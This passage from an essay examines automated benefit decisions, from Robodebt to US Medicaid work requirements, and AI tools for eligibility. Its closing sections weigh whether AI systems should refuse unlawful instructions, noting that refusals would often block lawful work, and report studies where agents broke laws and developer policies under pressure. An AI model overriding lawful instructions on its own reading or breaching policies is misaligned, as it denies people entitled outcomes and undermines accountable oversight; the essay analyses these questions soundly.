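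Australian social security law lets computer programs make decisions and treats those decisions as the department's own. The 2022 amendments that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering fairness, transparency, privacy and accessibility. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) reports that she had not done so more than three years later. DEWR had drafted a framework but was waiting for the government's wider rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the secretary could have issued the draft and revised it later. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will also require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate, though this won't show whether the programs follow the law.

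In the United States, the strongest protections for Medicaid claimants are general rules that don't mention AI. Before ending coverage, states must consider every basis of eligibility, cite the specific regulation that supports the decision and offer a fair hearing. These rules applied to TEDS, Tennessee's automated eligibility system, as they would have applied to a clerk. A White House memorandum from April 2025 requires federal agencies to test and oversee high-impact AI and to offer appeals, but it does not cover systems that states run themselves.

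States are now reprogramming their Medicaid eligibility systems to apply the 2025 budget law. By January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to show 80 hours a month of work or other approved activities. Disabled people are largely exempt, but the exemption will protect them only if the software has a record of their disability.

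## What changes when capable AI systems decide claims

An ordinary eligibility program can exempt a disabled person only if someone has entered the disability in the right field. A language model can read ordinary prose, so it could find the diagnosis in a scanned letter from the person's doctor. Benefit agencies have started to use such models, so far mostly to help staff who still make the decisions.

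### What agencies use now

Utah, Florida and Texas have software that sorts uploaded documents, extracts key facts and attaches them to the right case, according to Manatt's *Leaning Into Advanced Technologies to Support State Implementation*. Searchlight New Mexico's *New Mexico will use AI to implement Medicaid work requirements* reports that the state will use AI for parts of Medicaid's new work requirement, but caseworkers will make the final decisions. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* counts six agencies committed to using AI tools for the requirement and 21 more considering them.

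Nevada's tool goes further and drafts the decision. When someone appeals a ruling on unemployment benefits, a referee holds a video hearing. The tool, which Google built for the state, reads the transcript and the documents, compares them with the law and similar cases, and recommends a decision, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The referee must check and sign it. In March 2026, the state planned to start using the tool within weeks.

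The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that in tests on old appeals, the state's AI tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not use all the documents. The agency's director said both faults had been fixed. The contract requires nine in ten of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. If a fifth of appeals were difficult, a tool could meet that standard by getting every easy appeal right and half the difficult ones wrong.

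The promised time savings are also uncertain. The tool takes about five minutes and the referee's review another 10 to 30. Without the tool, the work takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. Simple appeals could therefore take longer than before, and for complicated ones the referee would have to check in half an hour what used to take hours. Okemwa's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services as saying that the saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". That may be too pessimistic, since the referee has just heard the testimony and can check the draft against it.

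### How well models apply eligibility rules

*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Beeck Center, Digital Government Hub, 2025) describes four experiments that Georgetown University researchers ran with the Medicaid and food-benefit rules of seven US states. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o eligibility questions, then gave GPT-4o the policy documents as well. They also had models write out the rules in a template and turn them into software code. The chatbots sometimes gave wrong information confidently. The code was better when the instructions were detailed and the policy was simple. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

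Caseworkers have to gather facts from applicants, so an eligibility test that supplies all the facts leaves out much of their job. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduced BeNYfits, a more realistic test. The model receives the rules for a benefit and questions a simulated applicant until it is ready to decide, using as few questions as possible. Tennessee's questionnaire failed at gathering facts because it had no question about whether people had received SSI.

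People also describe the same facts in different words. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models' answers to factual questions, including some about 50 US benefits, sometimes depended on how the user talked. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) found that search tools for benefit information looked reliable on questions phrased in agency language but failed on the plain language that applicants use. Those tools matched keywords, so a language model should handle paraphrases better. An agency can test its own system by rewording past cases several ways and counting how often the decision changes.

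The most detailed recent test of exceptions comes from a company with a commercial interest in the results. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) compared eight language models with the company's own system on 225 cases, though not every model took every part. More than half the cases used invented rules. One rule required spacecraft crew to have 500 flight hours and a licence. It exempted people aged 60 or over unless the mission was orbital, and always exempted anyone with 1,000 hours.

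In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. All seven mistakes were wrongful refusals, including the refusal of a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. Simpson and colleagues ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong, so an agency could not have caught these errors by rerunning the model and looking for disagreement. When the researchers told the model to consider each exemption separately, wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model also wrongly approved 20 applicants.

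By April, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had dropped from 62 to 60. Neither had a new name or version number. On the 99 cases based on real immigration rules, the strongest models had made no mistakes even in March, and newer models have since replaced all those tested. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. The unannounced changes are a more lasting problem, because two people with identical claims could get different decisions a month apart.

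OpenAI also withdrew one of the tested models between March and April, so the researchers couldn't rerun it. A benefit agency that lost access to its model this way could not reproduce a decision at an appeal hearing. It could avoid this by keeping its own copy of the model, or by using the approach that Simpson and colleagues sell, in which a language model drafts the rules and an ordinary program applies them. The program gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, but if the model misread the statute, the program will repeat that error.

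### Which earlier failures capability would repair

Robodebt averaged income partly because staff could not collect payslips for hundreds of thousands of people. A capable system could write to each employer, read the payroll files and enter the earnings for every fortnight. In Michigan, it could have asked Marcus's employer for his last day of work. In Tennessee, it could have read what Carlissa Caudill wrote in the margin of her form. It could also have noticed that under Australian law officials "may" cancel a payment, while the code cancelled it automatically.

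Code for America's *Identifying Use Cases for AI in Medicaid Delivery* suggests using AI to find records in different systems that belong to the same person. Such a tool might have separated DiJuana Davis's family from the one whose record Tennessee had merged with hers. It could also wrongly merge other families' records, so someone would still have to confirm doubtful matches.

Cheap checking also has a drawback. If a review cost almost nothing, an agency could pursue every A$30 overpayment from the past decade instead of only the largest discrepancies. Even if the debts were correct, people would still have to deal with the letters.

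Other failures had little to do with how capable the system was. Australian officials had legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began, and a more capable system given the same instruction would have done the same thing more efficiently. The Dutch benefits office would still have had its savings target. Joyce, the invented home-care applicant, could still lose three funding levels over a single point if she were assessed perfectly, and her assessor couldn't change the result.

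*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a way to check whether food-benefit decisions in California are legal, using the reasons in the county's notices, the state's rules and public appeal records. A legal aid office could use such a tool to find faulty notices quickly and help many more people appeal. But if each successful appeal corrected only one decision, the agency could keep making the same mistake.

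### Eighty hours a month

The new US Medicaid work requirement will test many of these points. It applies to adults who have Medicaid because their state expanded the programme, as 40 have done. They must work or volunteer at least 80 hours a month or study at least half-time. MPR News' *U.S. gives states 6 more months to remove people from Medicaid* (2026) lists exceptions for people over 64, carers of children under 14 and people too medically frail to work.

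The 2025 law also accepts monthly income of at least 80 times the federal minimum wage, which is $580. A cleaner who earns $10 an hour therefore needs only 58 hours of paid work. A program that checked only her hours would wrongly refuse her in any month when she worked at least 58 hours but fewer than 80. Someone who volunteers for 79 hours can't qualify through this income rule because the work is unpaid.

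Lena's hours also vary. States must check compliance at least every six months, and the law lets each state decide in how many of the months between checks a person must meet the requirement. Suppose Lena has an 80% chance of meeting it in any month, independently of the others.

| Months required out of six (invented example) | Lena's chance of failing |
|---|---|
| Any one | 0.006% |
| Any three | 1.7% |
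| All six | 74% |

Real months are less independent of each other, since someone who cleans holiday flats may have no work all winter. But the choice of one number still affects Lena far more than any likely improvement in the software.

States can spare people paperwork by using existing data, and the federal government is urging them to do so. But employers report wages by the quarter. Say Lena earns $300, $900 and $400 over three months. Her monthly average is $533, below the required $580, although she met the requirement in the second month.

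A state can still safely use the quarterly figure where it is conclusive. If one month is enough, an average of $580 or more proves that Lena qualifies, because her highest month cannot be below the average. If all three months must qualify, an average below $580 proves that she does not. In all other cases, the software should find out her monthly pay. For seasonal workers, averaging is lawful because the law uses a six-month average of their income.

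Medical frailty is harder to assess automatically. A model can find a diagnosis in a doctor's notes, but the federal standard depends on whether a condition "significantly impairs" work, a phrase as vague as "extensive assistance". A woman with multiple sclerosis may be able to work 80 hours in March and none in April. A federal court in Boston has ruled that the work requirement's rules for qualifying should not bind medically frail people, and two Democratic lawmakers warned that the issue could take months to settle.

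### Paperwork losses in Arkansas and Nebraska

Arkansas tried an 80-hour work requirement in 2018, and 18,000 people lost coverage in seven months. Adusumilli, in *The Technology Architecture for Work Requirement Implementation*, writes that research found most of them were working or exempt but couldn't manage the documentation. If so, most were wrongly denied coverage, even though Arkansas might have classified every file correctly on the evidence it had.

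Nebraska introduced the new federal work requirement early, in May 2026. More than nine in ten people due for renewal in July and August qualified, but the state refused 533. Only 43 of those lost coverage because they did not meet the requirement. Most had not shown that they were working or exempt. We can't calculate a rate of wrongful denial from these figures because they don't include how many of those people were in fact working or exempt.

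Forecasts of national coverage losses vary widely. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the federal Medicaid agency, CMS, expected 2.3 million people to lose coverage in 2027, rising to more than 3 million in 2028. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, projected between 4.9 million and 10.1 million for 2028. These totals include people who are no longer entitled to coverage.

CMS made its forecast before it offered states more time. The requirement starts on 1 January 2027, but on 13 November 2026 the agency announced an optional grace period until 30 June. States that use it must still assess everyone, but won't refuse or remove people solely for failing the requirement. States have until 11 December to decide whether to use it, according to Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026). Four states, including California and Connecticut, plan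 to delay, according to Casolo's *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (2026). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to roll back the requirement.

A state could use the grace period as a trial. Staff could phone a random sample of 400 people whom its system would have removed, and their employers, to check who was actually entitled to coverage. This would show, to within about five percentage points, what share were entitled, without anyone losing coverage.

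### The case for AI in keeping people enrolled

If missing paperwork causes most of the losses, software that finds the evidence could prevent many of them. In an article summarised by Stanford Health Policy, Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy recommend AI for tasks such as extracting facts from a scanned payslip, and for approving people automatically when the evidence is clear. They consider AI riskier for subjective judgements such as medical frailty, and say staff should handle uncertain cases.

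Suppose 100,000 people are due for an eligibility check and 92,000 of them are entitled to coverage. The state confirms 75,000 of those from existing data and asks the other 25,000 people for proof. If 30% of the 17,000 entitled people in that group don't reply, 5,100 wrongly lose coverage. Now suppose an AI system finds proof for 10,000 of the 17,000. If 30% of the remaining 7,000 don't reply, 2,100 wrongly lose coverage, which is 3,000 fewer than before. If the system also wrongly approves 5% of the 8,000 people who are not entitled, it adds 400 wrongful awards. The result is still an improvement, even if the two errors are equally bad.

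The benefit depends on letting the system approve people on its own but not refuse them. If it refused people whenever evidence was missing, all 17,000 entitled people whose eligibility existing data didn't confirm could lose coverage before anyone asked them for proof.

States have a financial reason to prefer stricter settings. From 2029, the federal government will penalise states whose eligibility error rate exceeds 3%. The rate counts only ineligible people whom the state kept enrolled, so wrongful removals don't raise it. Mello and Nagireddy argue that models should minimise wrongful removals, and that states rather than software companies should set the cut-offs and decide which cases go to staff. State governments are accountable for those choices, but they also face the penalty. A better AI system will find more evidence under these rules, but counting wrongful denials in the error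 rate would do more to change how states use the system.

### One misreading applied to everyone

Suppose 20,000 people depend on an exception that is easy to misread. If 200 officials handle 100 cases each, and each official has a 5% chance of misreading it, about ten will do so and 1,000 people will be wrongly refused. If one model with the same 5% chance handles all the cases, probably nobody will be wrongly refused, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that all 20,000 will be. The average number of wrongful refusals is the same, but no appeals system could cope with 20,000 of them, and some people would lose their homes while waiting for their appeals to be heard.

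A shared error is also easy to mistake for consistency. If ten out of 200 officials read a rule differently from the rest, claimants and their lawyers can compare decisions and ask why they differ. If a single model refuses everyone, there are no differing decisions to compare. The model is easier to correct, though, because one fix applies to all future decisions, while the agency would have to find and retrain each of the ten officials. A single model is therefore safer than many officials only if the agency tests it thoroughly and can reopen every affected case.

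Adding models helps less when they share mistakes, which can happen because they learn from much of the same text. If three models each had an independent 5% chance of misreading the exception, a majority would misread it only 0.7% of the time. Shared mistakes would raise that rate. In a set of 20 especially difficult insurance cases, Simpson and colleagues found that three of four set-ups, using models from two companies, wrongly approved the same claim, so a majority vote would have approved it too. One of the three also misjudged a project worth £499 million under a rule with a cut-off at £500 million.

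States that use the same software company may also share its errors. Thirty states plan to keep their existing software companies for the work requirement, and 16 of those use a company whose earlier Medicaid errors prompted complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

### Whether a system should refuse an unlawful instruction

An AI system that can interpret the law could detect that its instructions are unlawful. For example, a department might tell it to spread annual income over fortnights, but the system might interpret the statute as requiring each fortnight's actual income.

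Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents with government powers, including the power to decide eligibility for benefits, should refuse unlawful orders. Human officials sometimes refuse such orders because they respect the law or fear prosecution and lawsuits. An AI agent has no career or liberty to lose, and if its developers build it only to serve its superiors, which they call an "AI henchman", it will break the law whenever that suits those superiors. Courts often can't provide a remedy afterwards because governments and officials have various immunities, so developers have to design the agent to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to values chosen by developers because elected legislatures enacted it.

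Robodebt gives this argument some support, because officials continued the scheme despite legal warnings. But the proposal is less demanding than its name suggests, because it gives priority to foundational law, such as constitutional and criminal law, and leaves open how many other laws an agent should have to follow. A social security provision on fortnightly income could easily fall outside foundational law. An agent bound only by foundational law might have refused to falsify a record but agreed to average someone's pay.

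A system that followed the law would not have helped Dutch parents between 2012 and 2019 either. The Council of State had upheld the all-or-nothing rule, so the system would have applied it, probably more consistently than officials did. It could have departed from the rule only by treating a ruling of the country's highest court for these cases as wrong.

The main objection to letting a system refuse instructions it considers unlawful is that somebody has to choose how it interprets the law. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records participants' concern that the system will then apply that choice automatically and on a large scale. A software company could in effect settle a question that parliament had left open. If a government won an election on a promise to cut a benefit, its own software could block a lawful cut because of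 a contestable reading of the law.

A system that obeys every instruction also gives power to the official who writes the instructions, but a minister or a court can hold that official to account. So the objection is strong where lawyers could reasonably disagree, but much weaker where a court has already ruled against the exact practice.

Mistaken refusals would be common even with a good system. Suppose a department issues 1,000 instructions a year, ten of which are unlawful, and the system objects to 90% of the unlawful ones and 5% of the lawful ones. If it refused every instruction it objected to, it would block about 50 lawful instructions a year to stop nine unlawful ones.

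Current agents also may not refuse when they should. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) describes tests of AI agents in simulated workplaces where a task conflicted with EU law. The best model reached 70% compliance. In a second study, all 16 models violated their own developers' policies, at rates from 2% to 79%. The scenarios deliberately pressured the models, so ordinary benefit work may produce fewer violations. Still, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, have good reason to want governments to verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it public power.

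### Stopping and referring the case

A system could pause the disputed action and refer the question to a person instead of obeying or refusing. *Law-Following AI* allows for this, since its agents would consult human lawyers in some difficult cases. In the invented department, lawyers would then review 59 objections a year, which is manageable, and a mistaken objection would cause only a delay.

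The pause should protect the claimant. If a new debt is in doubt, the system should not send the demand. If a cut is in doubt, it should keep paying the old amount. If an instruction seems too generous, it should still pay and report the concern. It should pause every case the instruction affects, because pausing only the case where the question arose would treat people with identical claims differently.

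Officials can shelve legal advice, as they did with Robodebt, so the rules for referral inside a department need a deadline and a consequence for missing it. If no lawyer signs an answer within, say, 28 days, the action would stay suspended and the question would go to an outside body such as the Ombudsman. The answer should cite the statute or case it relies on, which the 2017 advice that allowed averaging did not do.

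Once the department has a signed answer, the system should normally carry out the instruction, even if it still rates the reading as wrong. A named person has taken responsibility, and claimants can challenge the reasons in court. The system should not carry out the instruction if a binding court ruling plainly prohibits the action, because a lawyer can't overrule a court and the software needs no discretion to follow the ruling.

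This procedure would probably have delayed Robodebt, and might have stopped it, because the lawyers who looked closely at averaging tended to find it unlawful. It would have helped the Dutch parents less, because the State Advocate had called the strict reading "arguable", and a cautious system given that answer would have applied the all-or-nothing rule.
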